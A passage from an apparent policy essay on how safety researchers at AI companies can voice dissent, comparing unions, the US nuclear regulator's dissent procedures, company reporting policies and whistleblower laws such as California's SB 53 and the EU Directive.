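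Acting in a group gave some protection, since no company could easily dismiss over a thousand signatories across the industry. But OpenAI dismissed Wang, who had signed the letter, over something she later did alone. Acting in a group was also not essential for protection, because Hubinger posted under his own name and stayed at Anthropic.

It is harder to test whether agreeing with management protected employees. Altman endorsed pacing within days of Coxon's resignation, so OpenAI employees who called for it after that were repeating company policy. Korbak and Balesni were arguing about decisions their managers still had to make, such as how much METR could see and which designs to pursue. But the three OpenAI researchers lost their jobs even though the company's leaders say they agree with them about keeping models' reasoning readable. Hubinger went beyond management's view when he endorsed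 an attack on his own employer before Amodei had published his essay, and he kept his job.

OpenAI had also dismissed two researchers in 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Aschenbrenner says he was really dismissed for taking security concerns to the board. Some former employees see a pattern, including Girish Sastry, who wrote that the company "has been here many times" and relies on people forgetting its vague explanations.

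These two episodes involve five people at one company, so they are better grounds for suspicion of OpenAI than for any claim about AI companies in general. Safety researchers also talk to outside evaluators more than most staff do, which gives them more chances to break a rule on confidential information even if the company enforces it fairly. Showing that OpenAI punishes dissent would require comparing how it treats critics with how it treats other staff who commit the same breach. News coverage also skews the sample, because newspapers report the dismissal of a safety researcher but not that of a salesperson who commits a similar breach.

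The dismissals could silence people even if they were justified. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise concerns. His evidence is second-hand and he has a grievance, but the fear would be reasonable, because OpenAI's staff know that talking to auditors figured in two of the dismissals and do not know exactly what was allowed. Wang worried that employees would be too frightened to tell auditors what was going on. Auditors can read logs without help, but may not know which ones matter unless an employee tells them.

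The three asked OpenAI to write clear rules on working with outside safety organisations. Anthropic published part of such a rule in October, when it agreed to give METR's staff access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic told its employees to share information with METR except in certain categories, including the designs of Anthropic's models. An employee may think that exception is too broad, but she can follow it without guessing what it covers.

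### Leaving, or staying and organising

In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind current AI, accepts that staff inside a company have information and resources that outsiders lack. But he argues that safety work there does not slow the race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicts with the goal of shipping the next model. He asks people to leave and join efforts such as LawZero, the non-profit he founded. Resigning frees an employee from the threat of dismissal but ends her access to new test results.

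Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff two days after Coxon resigned. The Coalition is for people who may want to stay in their jobs, and it aims to help workers act together to "hold a company to its safety commitments". Mishkin asked staff to consider whether they should leave, and also "how to use your leverage in staying". The Coalition's membership is not public, and it is not known to have negotiated anything with an employer.

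In November the blogger Scott Alexander went further, arguing in Astral Codex Ten that AI researchers should form unions, or something like them, because companies cannot easily replace researchers. He says Starbucks workers need the law to make their employer negotiate, but an AI company would want to negotiate anyway if a dozen leading researchers threatened to walk out. They could demand fair procedures for dismissal, hold the company to a date for admitting outside evaluators, or ask how much computing power it gives to safety work. He adds that executives might benefit, because their promises would be more believable if a union would protest when they broke them.

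Alexander's most ambitious idea is for unions at two companies to work together. Suppose OpenAI told its researchers to build a looped transformer, which runs its calculations through the same layers repeatedly and so hides more of its reasoning. Altman might say that Anthropic would build one if OpenAI didn't. OpenAI's union could then ask Anthropic's whether its members would strike to prevent that. If they would, neither company would need to fear the other getting ahead. Alexander concedes that Meta or the Chinese company DeepSeek could still build one.

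### What American labour law protects

Alexander relies on the National Labor Relations Act, and he is right that employees don't need a recognised union to use it. Section 7 protects "concerted activities" for "mutual aid or protection". In *NLRB v. Washington Aluminum* (1962), seven machinists with no union walked out of a freezing workshop, and the Supreme Court held that their employer could not dismiss them for it. One employee can also be protected if she speaks for colleagues or is trying to get them to act together. The engineer in the example would probably not be protected if she took her results to a newspaper on her own initiative.

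Alexander defines concerted activity as two or more workers doing "anything vaguely labor-activism-shaped", which understates the requirement that the activity concern the employees' interests as employees. In *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978), the Supreme Court read this requirement broadly enough to protect a newsletter that urged workers to lobby on labour laws, but said that some causes would be too remote from their jobs. In 2004 the National Labor Relations Board refused to protect two nursing-home employees who had reported excessive heat to a state hotline, because their complaint was about the residents' conditions and not their own. An AI engineer who warns that a model endangers its users would face the same objection.

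Alexander's demands therefore vary in strength. Campaigns for fair dismissal procedures or whistleblower protection are plainly about working conditions, as are complaints that the safety team is understaffed. He suggests that staff could also campaign against self-improving AI because it would automate their jobs. That should work if the campaign is really about their jobs. A demand for outside auditors is weaker unless staff can connect it to their own treatment, for instance by asking that nobody be punished for answering an auditor's questions. A refusal to build a looped transformer is weaker still because it concerns product design, and Alexander himself doubts that the end of the world would count as a bad working condition.

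Employees can also lose protection because of how they speak. In 1953, the Supreme Court let a television station dismiss technicians for disloyalty after they handed out leaflets during a pay dispute that attacked the quality of its programmes without mentioning the dispute. In *MikLin Enterprises v. NLRB* (2017), a federal appeals court reached a similar result for Jimmy John's workers, although their posters did mention their grievance, a lack of paid sick leave. The posters warned customers that sick employees might be making their food. AI staff could lose on the same reasoning if they told the public that their company's model was dangerous as part of a campaign over safety staffing.

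Striking is riskier than Alexander first suggests, though his notes cover some of the risk. An employer may not dismiss people for a lawful strike over working conditions, but it may usually hire permanent replacements. Alexander says it can then fire the strikers. Strictly, they remain entitled to return when suitable jobs open up, though that may not help much once another researcher has taken their job. Alexander is broadly right that staff can also strike over a cause unrelated to their work if they accept that the company may dismiss them. For most of his plan, then, researchers are protected mainly by being hard to replace.

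He does not mention supervisors, whom the Act excludes. A supervisor uses independent judgement, on the employer's behalf, to hire, dismiss, discipline, reward, assign or responsibly direct other employees, or can effectively recommend such steps. Job titles don't determine who is covered. A programme manager with no such power over colleagues would be covered, while a research scientist who runs a team and assigns its work might not be. Courts also exclude managerial employees, who help to make and carry out company policy. The Act expressly covers professionals, so most researchers should qualify, but safety team leaders may not. A company could lawfully dismiss a supervisor for joining the union's protest, unless another law protected her.

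The plan for two unions also depends on antitrust law. Alexander is right that unions have more freedom here than companies. Under *United States v. Hutcheson* (1941), a union that acts in its own interest, without combining with businesses, is largely exempt. The exemption is less secure when a union helps employers restrain each other. If Altman and Amodei encouraged their unions to agree on a ban that the companies could not lawfully agree on themselves, a court could treat it as a deal between competitors. Alexander admits that his example may be borderline. He welcomes that because a lawsuit would bring publicity and might outlast the period in which staff have any leverage, but employees who would have to pay lawyers might disagree.

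He also proposes the gentler name "OpenAI Research Council". Staff would have to run the council without the company's money whatever its name, because the Act forbids employers to dominate or fund labour organisations.

None of this would clearly have helped the three OpenAI researchers. Korbak was talking to METR as part of his job, Balesni's proposal concerned the design of models, and Wang's access to email was not a group activity. Their best argument would be that OpenAI dismissed them to deter staff from acting together, perhaps by making an example of people who had signed the petition. They would need evidence of that motive and would still have to connect the petition to working conditions. They have six months from their dismissal to file a charge with the Board, and none of them is known to have done so. If they won, the Board could order OpenAI to reinstate them with back pay,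 but could not fine it.

### Unions and professional bodies as protectors

A recognised union could have helped them in a way that the informal group Alexander prefers could not. Under *NLRB v. Weingarten* (1975), an employee with a recognised union can ask for a representative at an interview that she reasonably believes may lead to discipline. The Board does not currently extend this right to workplaces without one. When OpenAI's investigators asked three people to unlock their phones, a representative might have advised them to ask first what they were accused of. Many union contracts also require just cause for dismissal and let an independent arbitrator reinstate the employee. Under such a contract, OpenAI would have had to show the arbitrator its evidence. However, staff would normally need majority support and an employer willing to agree to the contract, and Alexander expects AI unions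 to avoid formal recognition.

A professional body could offer advice and publicity without that support, but it has less power over an employer, as the IEEE's late brief for the BART engineers showed. A union at the engineer's own company could, the same afternoon, ask her colleagues to stop work on the release. They might refuse, and the law might not protect them if they agreed, but the company would have to take the threat seriously within her three weeks.

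An American union could expel a member for criticising it, as a voluntary society could, but it could not put her out of work, as a licensing board could. Since 1959, federal law has also given union members a right to express their views and criticise their leaders, subject to reasonable rules. That right would matter to an engineer whose union had given up a safety demand in exchange for better pay. Members of the ACM have no equivalent statutory protection.

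Such a trade is the main weakness of relying on a union. A union serves its members, and many AI researchers own shares in companies that plan to sell stock to the public within a year. They might vote for a slower release when the danger frightens them, but oppose one that would cost them money. A professional body has conflicts of its own, as ASCE's grant from the Army Corps showed, but it can tell its members to put the public first and can admit people who don't work for the companies. It can also support people the American Act does not cover, such as team leaders and engineers in London.

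## Formal dissent procedures: the US nuclear regulator and the AI laboratories

Unions and professional bodies give dissenters support from outside management, but an employer can also set up an internal dissent procedure, which lets staff record a disagreement and receive a reasoned answer. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses and inspects nuclear power stations, has an unusually detailed one. NRC staff sometimes disagree about technical judgements that affect public safety, as the engineer in the example does with her manager. But they are civil servants at a regulator that sells no product, so their experience is only indirect evidence about AI staff.

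### How a differing professional opinion works

The NRC calls a formal objection to one of its established positions a differing professional opinion. Under its rules (NRC, 2023), almost any employee or contractor can file one on a technical, legal or policy question, except the commissioners and staff in confidential or policy-making posts. A separate procedure, called non-concurrence, covers drafts still under review. The engineer's company has not yet released its model, so under the NRC's system she would probably file a non-concurrence.

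An employee normally has to discuss the problem with managers before filing an opinion. She then completes a form that describes the agency's position, her reasons for disagreeing, the likely consequences if the agency does not change its position, and some alternatives. To keep her name secret, she can ask a manager to file the form for her, though the NRC warns that it may not always be able to protect her identity. The NRC does not accept fully anonymous filings under this procedure.

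A panel, usually of three experts, then reviews the objection. The employee can suggest members, and the panel normally includes one of them. The chair is a senior manager or adviser, usually from another office, and can never be her supervisor or her supervisor's supervisor. As far as possible, the panel excludes anyone who helped form the disputed position. Its members first seek her agreement on a written summary of her concerns, so that they do not answer an easier question than the one she asked. They should ignore her qualifications and possible motives. In its bridge case, by contrast, the NSPE's ethics board considered the engineer's expertise.

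The panel can only advise. The head of the office that produced the disputed document usually makes the decision, and must explain it in enough detail for an independent reader to follow. The procedure's main weakness is that this person may have approved the original position. An employee, but not a contractor, can appeal to the agency's executive director, or to the commissioners if her office reports to them. She cannot appeal further, and must carry out any tasks that follow from the decision even if she still disagrees.

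The 2023 rules set a target of 135 business days, or just over six months, for a decision. This allowed 10 days for screening, 10 for trying to settle the matter informally, 10 to appoint the panel, 75 for its report and 30 for the decision. An appeal could add 77 days, bringing the total to about ten months.

While a case is open, staff share the records only with people who need them. An employee who coordinates with her managers can discuss the case at meetings of the NRC's advisory committees, including public ones. Once the case closes, she can ask the agency to publish the file, with or without her name. Managers decide what to release, but anyone can request the file under the Freedom of Information Act. The agency keeps the file for 30 years.

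Employees who use the procedure keep their right to take a safety concern to the agency's Inspector General, to Congress or to the Office of Special Counsel, which handles complaints from federal whistleblowers. The rules contain no similar assurance about taking a concern to newspapers.

### Faster answers since March 2026

In March 2026 the NRC cut its target for differing professional opinions to between 11 and 21 business days, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026). The new target for non-concurrences, which had historically taken 59 days, is 11 to 15. Congress had told the agency to keep each objection's effect on its schedule in proportion to the objection's safety significance. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), which held a workshop with former commissioners, managers and staff, also argued that the agency should hear differing views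 without devoting disproportionate resources to them. The revision may have changed other parts of the 2023 rules.

The AI engineer has three weeks, or 15 business days, before the model's release, so a review of 59 business days would end about two months after the release. Under the new target, she would have an answer by release day at the latest.

The NRC saves time partly by having reviewers work on nothing else until they finish, which should not make their work worse. It also uses a new screening tool to rank each objection by safety significance, and the ranking determines how much effort the objection receives. This is riskier because people often disagree about how significant a safety issue is. If the person doing the ranking agreed with the engineer's manager, her objection would get a brief review even if she was right.

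Mike King, the NRC's executive director for operations, told Nuclear News that reviews would be as thorough as before. The agency had tried the new process on two non-concurrences, which took 7.5 business days on average. This shows that the agency can respond quickly, but two cases are too few to judge the quality of its responses.

### Few objections and a persistent fear of reprisal

King said that staff use the formal procedures about ten times a year or less, although the NRC makes thousands of decisions. Staff may settle most disagreements informally, or they may be afraid to file. Harrison (2018), in *Differing Views Program Improvement Project*, an internal NRC review, accepted that the number of filings can rise or fall for good or bad reasons and so does not measure how well the procedures work. Harrison collected more than 400 concerns about the procedures. The agency's tracking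 data confirmed the complaints about delay but could not be used to test the others. It is not known how often an objection has changed a decision.

In 2013, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission surveyed staff who had formally dissented, and three quarters of the participants reported poor performance reviews afterwards, according to Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014). 63% felt excluded from work activities, and a quarter said that supervisors or colleagues had verbally abused them. Only 32% thought that the agency had fully considered their views before it decided. These are the objectors' own accounts. The Inspector General's office substantiated several of the claims about poor reviews, which strengthens the evidence, but a poor review after an objection is not always a punishment for it.

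The 2016 results look even worse, but very few people file objections. Utility Dive reports that every response came from someone who felt excluded from work and passed over for advancement. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*, though critical of the agency, concedes that all the 2016 responses could have come from one person. The NRC removed these figures from the published version of its study because readers might have identified the respondents.

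Surveys of the whole workforce avoid that problem. In 2015, 68% of NRC employees said they could raise any concern without fear of retaliation, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists. One in five had heard of someone who got a negative reaction in the past year after raising a differing view. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture* also reports that only 15% would be willing to use the differing professional opinion programme to raise a safety concern. The group, which campaigns for stricter nuclear safety, attributes the low figure to fear, but some of the other 85% may have preferred to talk to a manager. These surveys are also more than ten years old.

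The agency's own study, published with NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018), reached a more cautious conclusion: perceptions of reprisal may discourage staff from raising concerns, but the data did not conclusively show reprisal to be pervasive. The study treated perceived reprisal as seriously as actual reprisal, because employees who believe a colleague suffered for objecting may keep quiet even if they are mistaken.

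The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Review of NRC’s Differing Professional View/Differing Professional Opinion Program* (2000) reports that reviews in 1987, 1989 and 1994 had already found that staff feared reprisals. Almost thirty years after the 1987 review, about a third of the workforce still did not say they could speak without fear. An AI company that promises not to retaliate should therefore not assume that its staff believe it.

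### What the AI companies promise

AI companies' published policies deal mainly with broken rules, whereas the NRC's procedure also covers disagreements where nobody has broken a rule. For example, the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, let any employee report a possible violation of the framework or a concern about how the company was applying it. These reports fell under a separate policy that includes an anonymous hotline and forbids retaliation. OpenAI promised to investigate reports and correct any violation it confirmed.

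Anthropic described a clearer route to the board in the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Staff could report anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy. Anthropic promised to protect staff who did so from retaliation and to give them a way to take complaints about the officer to a director. Other complaints would reach the board only through the officer, who had to report substantial cases and general trends.

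In its 2025 risk management framework, xAI also promised that staff could report non-compliance anonymously and would be protected from retaliation. Google and Meta have relied mainly on company-wide codes of conduct, which forbid retaliation and let staff report suspected breaches of the law or company rules. These codes cover many kinds of misconduct, including bribery and harassment, and were not designed for disagreements about whether a model passed a test.

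The companies may have more detailed procedures than they publish, especially now that California requires large developers to give staff an anonymous internal channel for reporting certain serious dangers. In the summer of 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, found that only one of seven companies, OpenAI, had published its full whistleblowing policy. Others may have done so since.

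A route limited to breaches would serve the engineer in the example poorly. She could report a violation of the company's limit if her manager had accepted the failed result and released the model anyway, but he says the test was badly designed. A compliance officer could find that he acted in good faith and close the case without deciding who was right about the test. OpenAI's wording gives an employee a better chance, since a badly judged test result could count as a concern about how the company applies its framework. An NRC panel would have to examine the test itself. No AI company is known to publish a procedure that promises staff a panel from outside the disputed team, a deadline, written reasons and an appeal.

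Anonymity is also harder to combine with a technical review than with a simple report of wrongdoing. Reviewers need to ask the engineer how she ran the test, and if only a few people had access to the results, her manager could guess who had complained. The NRC's use of a surrogate is a reasonable compromise, because a trusted person can pass questions and answers between her and the panel. The surrogate would still not hide her identity if only she had run the test.

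### Grading speak-up culture

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues graded the policies that 12 companies had published for managing catastrophic risks. They gave each company a percentage score on each of 65 weighted criteria, quoted the passages that supported the score, explained their reasoning and suggested improvements. Risk culture, one of six areas of governance they assessed, includes speak-up culture, meaning whether staff can raise concerns without fear.

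Anthropic had the highest overall score, at 34%, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, had the lowest, at 8%. The median score was 18% overall and 20% for governance. A company that adopted the best governance practices found among the 12 companies would have scored 75%, so most could improve a great deal by copying their competitors.

The graders worked from published policies, so a company could earn credit for a hotline that nobody trusted or lose credit for a good procedure that it described only to its staff. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that documented commitments may not reflect what companies do, and that they assessed whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. The NRC would probably do very well on this kind of test. Its rules on differing opinions run to dozens of pages and forbid reprisals, but many of its staff were still afraid to object.

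The assessment also gave seven of the 12 companies a score of zero for involving internal auditors, who could check whether managers had dealt with a complaint properly. Most companies used phrases such as "as appropriate" for important steps like pausing development, and it was often unclear who had the final decision or a veto, so an engineer might not know who could stop a release. Stelling and colleagues also found that some commitments appeared to have weakened in later versions without a clear justification, so an engineer should check that a promise is still in force before relying on it.

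Surveys of AI company staff would be better evidence of speak-up culture than published policies. A company could ask the questions the NRC asked in 2015, such as whether employees can raise any concern without fear and whether they have heard of someone who suffered for doing so. It is unclear how many AI staff know about their employers' procedures or trust them. The researchers whom OpenAI dismissed and the engineers who left Google DeepMind described colleagues as afraid to speak, but people who leave after a dispute are not a representative sample.

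Companies could also publish how many safety concerns they receive, how quickly they answer and how often they change a decision as a result. To test a promise of no retaliation, they could compare the later pay and promotions of people who raised concerns with those of similar colleagues. If very few people had raised concerns, detailed figures might identify them, as the NRC feared. In that case, an outside auditor could examine the records and publish only its conclusions.

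### Containing dissent or recording it

Critics can argue that internal procedures contain dissent without acting on it, and some of the NRC's own documents support this. In its study of reprisal, the NRC listed employees taking issues to Congress, interest groups or the media among the harms that fear of reprisal could cause. It therefore valued its procedures partly because they kept disputes inside the agency. The people Harrison interviewed also broadly agreed that the NRC would keep the procedures even if they never changed a decision, because it valued giving staff a formal hearing.

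A formal hearing has some value, but an employee who thinks a reactor is unsafe wants the agency to do something about the reactor. If the procedure never changed decisions, it would take up months of her time and then require her to help carry out the decision she had opposed. At an AI company, a slow review could also keep an engineer quiet until after a model's release. Both the Right to Warn letter and the Engineering Council expect staff to try internal routes first, so her employer could say she had not finished trying them while its review was open.

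A deadline for answering would help, as would a rule that the release must wait for the answer. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) makes similar proposals for a possible US government project to build AI that matches or exceeds people at all cognitive tasks: a dissent channel that resolves concerns instead of just collecting them, and a way for technical staff to trigger an emergency pause. At the NRC, senior officials decide whether an urgent objection needs immediate action.

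A pause could let one mistaken employee hold up every release, so a company could limit it to the time a panel needs (two to four weeks on the NRC's new timetable) and refuse to pause again for the same objection without new evidence. A pause would also give managers, who otherwise benefit from delay, a reason to answer quickly.

Defenders of internal procedures can reply that even an unsuccessful objection leaves a written record, which makes a later public warning stronger. The engineer could show what she had told the company, when she had told it and how it had answered. If her manager had found a real fault in the test, his written reasons might convince her and prevent a false alarm. If he had not, outside experts could see that his answer was weak. The record would also make it harder for the company to claim, after dismissing her, that it had not known about her concern. It would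 help her with a professional body too, as the boiler engineer's internal efforts helped him with the NSPE's board.

This reply works better for the NRC than for an AI company, because the public can ask to see the NRC's files. Openness may also make staff more willing to speak. Harrison reports that the US Food and Drug Administration improved its staff survey results by making differing opinions much more visible, and he recommended more transparency about outcomes at the NRC. At an AI company, the engineer's objection, the panel's report and the manager's answer would probably all be confidential, so she could take them to a regulator or a court but could not safely give them to a newspaper.

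A company that wanted its procedure to do more than contain dissent could promise in advance to publish any safety objection it had overruled, along with its answer, when it released the model. It could omit the engineer's name and any details that would help someone misuse the model. Similarly, the NRC must tell readers where to find a published differing opinion when it asks for public comment on the document that the opinion disputes.

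## Whistleblower laws that cover AI laboratory staff

If an engineer's objection fails inside the company, she can take her record of it to an outside authority. Whistleblower laws differ on what she may report and to whom. None gives the engineer in the example a simple right to show her failed test to a newspaper.

The table's entry for each law applies if she works under that law and reasonably believes she has evidence of the kind of danger or breach it covers.

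| Law | Tells her manager | Tells a regulator | Tells a newspaper | Binds a professional body? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California: SB 53 | Protected | Protected | Not protected | No |
| New York: Labor Law section 740 | Protected | Protected, usually after telling her employer | Not protected | No |
| United States: AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill) | Would be protected | Would be protected | Would not be protected | No |
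| European Union: Whistleblower Directive | Protected if she uses the company's reporting channel | Protected | Protected in an emergency, or if the authorities fail to act | Possibly |
| United Kingdom: Public Interest Disclosure Act | Protected | Protected if the regulator is on an official list, harder otherwise | Protected on strict conditions | No |

### California's SB 53

California enacted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, in September 2025. The archive AGORA reproduces the Act in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). It applies to frontier developers, defined as those that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 calculations. Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties, such as publishing and following a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

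The Act mainly protects "covered employees", meaning employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". If these employees have reasonable cause to believe that a developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, the developer may not punish them for reporting it or use a contract to prevent them from doing so. The same protection applies to reports that the developer has broken the Act's transparency rules.

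A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

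The engineer in the example tests models for safety, so she is probably a covered employee. Whether SB 53 protects her report depends on what the dangerous requests were about. If the model gave usable instructions for a biological weapon, she would have a good argument. If it helped people write malware, she might not, because the definition excludes cyberattacks directed by a human, however large (LawAI, *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*). LawAI also worries that the threshold of 50 people will deter staff from reporting, since nobody can confidently calculate such a number for a new technology.

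A breach of the transparency rules might be easier to show, but it would probably come too late. If the company's framework says it will not release a model that exceeds the limit, the company would break that promise only on release day, and SB 53 protects reports that a developer "has violated" the rules. The company might also break the law if it published a summary of its safety tests that was misleading because it left out her result. Until the release, she would probably have to base her report on the danger itself.

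SB 53 protects her if she tells her manager, because he has authority over her. She could also tell another covered employee who has authority to investigate or correct the problem. A large developer must also provide an anonymous internal channel, update the person who made the report every month, and report to officers and directors at least every quarter. She has only three weeks, so the model could be on sale before her first update. LawAI found another weakness. Staff can use the channel if they act in good faith, but the ban on retaliation requires reasonable cause. An employee who honestly reported weak evidence could lose her anonymity and then her job, and have no claim under this part of the Act.

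Outside the company, she could report to California's Attorney General or a federal authority. LawAI doubted in early 2026 that either could do much, because the Attorney General had no clear mandate to act unless a company had broken the law, and no federal authority had established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks. Her report would be protected, but the public might never see it. It would be exempt from public records requests, and the yearly report that the Attorney General must publish from 2027 will cover employees' disclosures only in anonymised and aggregated form.

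SB 53 does not list journalists among the recipients of protected disclosures. The Act doesn't forbid an employee to speak to one, but it wouldn't stop the company from dismissing her for it. The list also omits outside evaluators such as METR, so the Act would not clearly have protected the OpenAI researchers for what they told METR.

If the company retaliated against her for a protected report, SB 53 would help her in court. Once she showed that the report had contributed to her dismissal, the company would need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway, according to the version of the law on FindLaw. It could not win by alleging a breach of trust that it refused to describe. The court could also temporarily order the company to stop retaliating, and must consider the chilling effect on her colleagues when deciding whether to do so. An appeal would not suspend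 the order. The state can fine a company at most $10,000 for retaliation, which LawAI calls meagre for companies of this size, although a successful lawsuit could cost a company much more.

### How many people SB 53 leaves out

Early drafts of SB 53 protected any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. Legislators narrowed this coverage in the first week of September 2025, days after an earlier round of weakening that San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* dates to 29 August. A California State Assembly committee analysis attributes the narrowing to "opposition concerns". Three months before the September change, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025),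 written at the governor's request, had named whistleblower protections as a key way to make AI companies more transparent.

The most serious gap is that contractors are excluded. LawAI notes that AI companies often hire them to test models for safety. California's general whistleblower law also excludes them. If the engineer had run the same test as a contractor, she would have no protection unless she could persuade a court that she was really an employee.

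SB 53 protects covered employees who report a foreseeable catastrophic risk before anyone is hurt. A San Francisco Public Press table comparing SB 53 with other laws wrongly lists reports made before any harm occurs as unprotected. Three of the Act's four kinds of critical safety incident do require harm, but the Act uses that term to determine which employees are covered.

Staff outside the safety teams also have some protection, because section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code covers any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law to a government agency or a superior. SB 53 gave companies new legal duties, and employees can report breaches of those too. For example, a salesperson who discovered that her company had published a false claim about catastrophic risk could report it to the Attorney General. But she would not be protected if she reported a danger that broke no law.

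Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, told the San Francisco Public Press that if too many people had protection, some would use it unfairly against the companies. He also wanted to protect trade secrets. Protecting trade secrets is a better reason to limit who may receive a report than who may make one, since the Attorney General can keep a secret whether it comes from a contractor or an employee.

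Employees may not know whether the Act covers their company. In January 2026, LawAI counted only two publicly known frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI. Others have probably passed the computing threshold since, but not all of them publish their computing figures.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will require large developers to disclose their safety measures and report incidents. The San Francisco Public Press reports that the state will rely on its existing law, section 740 of the Labor Law, to protect whistleblowers. Section 740 suits engineers better than SB 53 because it covers contractors and former employees, and it protects reports of "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety" even if nobody has broken a law. LawAI notes that a significant danger to one person can be enough.

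In New York, the engineer could safely tell her manager. Before going to a public body, she would normally have to make a good-faith effort to alert her employer, which she has already done. Exceptions cover cases such as imminent and serious danger. Section 740 would not protect a newspaper interview, because a newspaper is not a public body.

In September 2026 New York's Attorney General, Letitia James, asked people who knew of unsafe or illegal conduct at AI companies to report it confidentially to her office through a secure portal. According to a law firm's summary on Mondaq, the powers she could use until the RAISE Act takes effect include a state data security law, the federal law against computer hacking and her general enforcement authority. She could therefore investigate a company that failed to protect its users' data more easily than one whose model had failed a safety test.

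James's call could mislead an engineer in San Francisco. SB 53 protects reports of catastrophic risks to California's Attorney General or a federal authority, but not to James. California's general whistleblower law might protect a report to her office, since it covers reports to "a government or law enforcement agency", but the engineer must reasonably believe that someone has broken a law. An engineer who wanted to warn about a lawful but dangerous release would be safer writing to California's Attorney General.

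Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, SB 315. Separately, the state's general Whistleblower Act has since 2025 protected employees who tell a government agency or a superior about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The Act does not cover reports to the press.

### The federal bill

In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley, the Republican chair of the Judiciary Committee, introduced a bipartisan bill to protect AI staff nationwide. The U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would protect current and former employees and contractors who report a breach of federal law connected with AI, a security lapse that might let someone steal advanced AI, or a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security.

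That last category fits the engineer's case well. She could argue that her manager had failed to respond appropriately to a failed test, without having to predict 50 casualties or wait for the release. Luskin writes in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* that staff would only have to act in good faith, without proving that anyone had broken a law. The bill is a little stricter because it requires a reasonable belief, so an engineer who sincerely but carelessly misread her test might not qualify.

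The bill would protect the engineer if she told her manager, a regulator, the police or a member of Congress. Including Congress is useful because its members can publicise a danger without the company's permission. But she could not control whether they did so, and the bill would not protect her if she went to a newspaper herself.

Under the bill, an employee who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor, and could sue if it had not made a final decision within 180 days. If she won, she would get her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation. No contract could waive these rights or force her into private arbitration. The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) describes a six-year period for filing a claim, but that period applies to the lawsuit. She would have only 90 days to file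 the complaint, because the bill adopts the procedure of an aviation statute with that limit. An employee who relied on the six-year period could miss this deadline and lose her claim.

In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. According to the Legal 500, the bill was still pending on 5 November.

Grassley's bill contains nothing that would override state protections, so staff could probably use both. Other federal proposals could weaken SB 53, which does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the *80,000 Hours Podcast*, describes a draft bill from Anthropic that would stop states from requiring AI companies to publish safety plans, obtain independent evaluations or report incidents. Anthropic has said it will rewrite the part on state law. Even if such a bill kept bans on retaliation,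 employees could no longer report breaches of California's transparency rules, and covered employees would be left with only the catastrophic-risk test.

President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that directs the US Attorney General to challenge state AI laws in court. The order can't repeal SB 53 by itself, so the law's protections remain in force until a court blocks it or Congress overrides it.

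### The European Union

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) protects people who report breaches of EU law in certain fields. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has extended this protection to people who report breaches of the Act. Each member state writes the Directive into its own law, so the details vary. Britain left the EU before the deadline for adopting the Directive, so it never had to do so.

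The Directive covers employees, self-employed contractors, shareholders, board members, trainees, former staff and job applicants. It also protects colleagues and relatives who could face retaliation for someone else's report, which matters in an industry that often employs both members of a couple.

The report must concern a breach of EU law, so a general fear that AI is developing too fast would not qualify. But the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and the engineer could argue that releasing her model would break that duty. She would not have to wait for the release, because the Directive covers breaches that are "very likely to occur". It also covers conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without technically breaking it, which might include a company redesigning a test so that its model would pass.

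Talking to her manager might not be enough to protect her, because the Directive covers internal reports made through the channels that companies with 50 or more workers must set up, and her manager may not be part of one. She would be safer repeating the concern through the official channel. The company must acknowledge her report within seven days but has another three months to tell her what it is doing about it, so it could obey the law and still release the model before replying.

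She could also report to an outside authority without first using the company's channel. The European Commission supervises general-purpose models, and reports to EU bodies qualify for protection on the same terms as reports to national ones. The Commission can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, so it has more power to act on her report than California's Attorney General.

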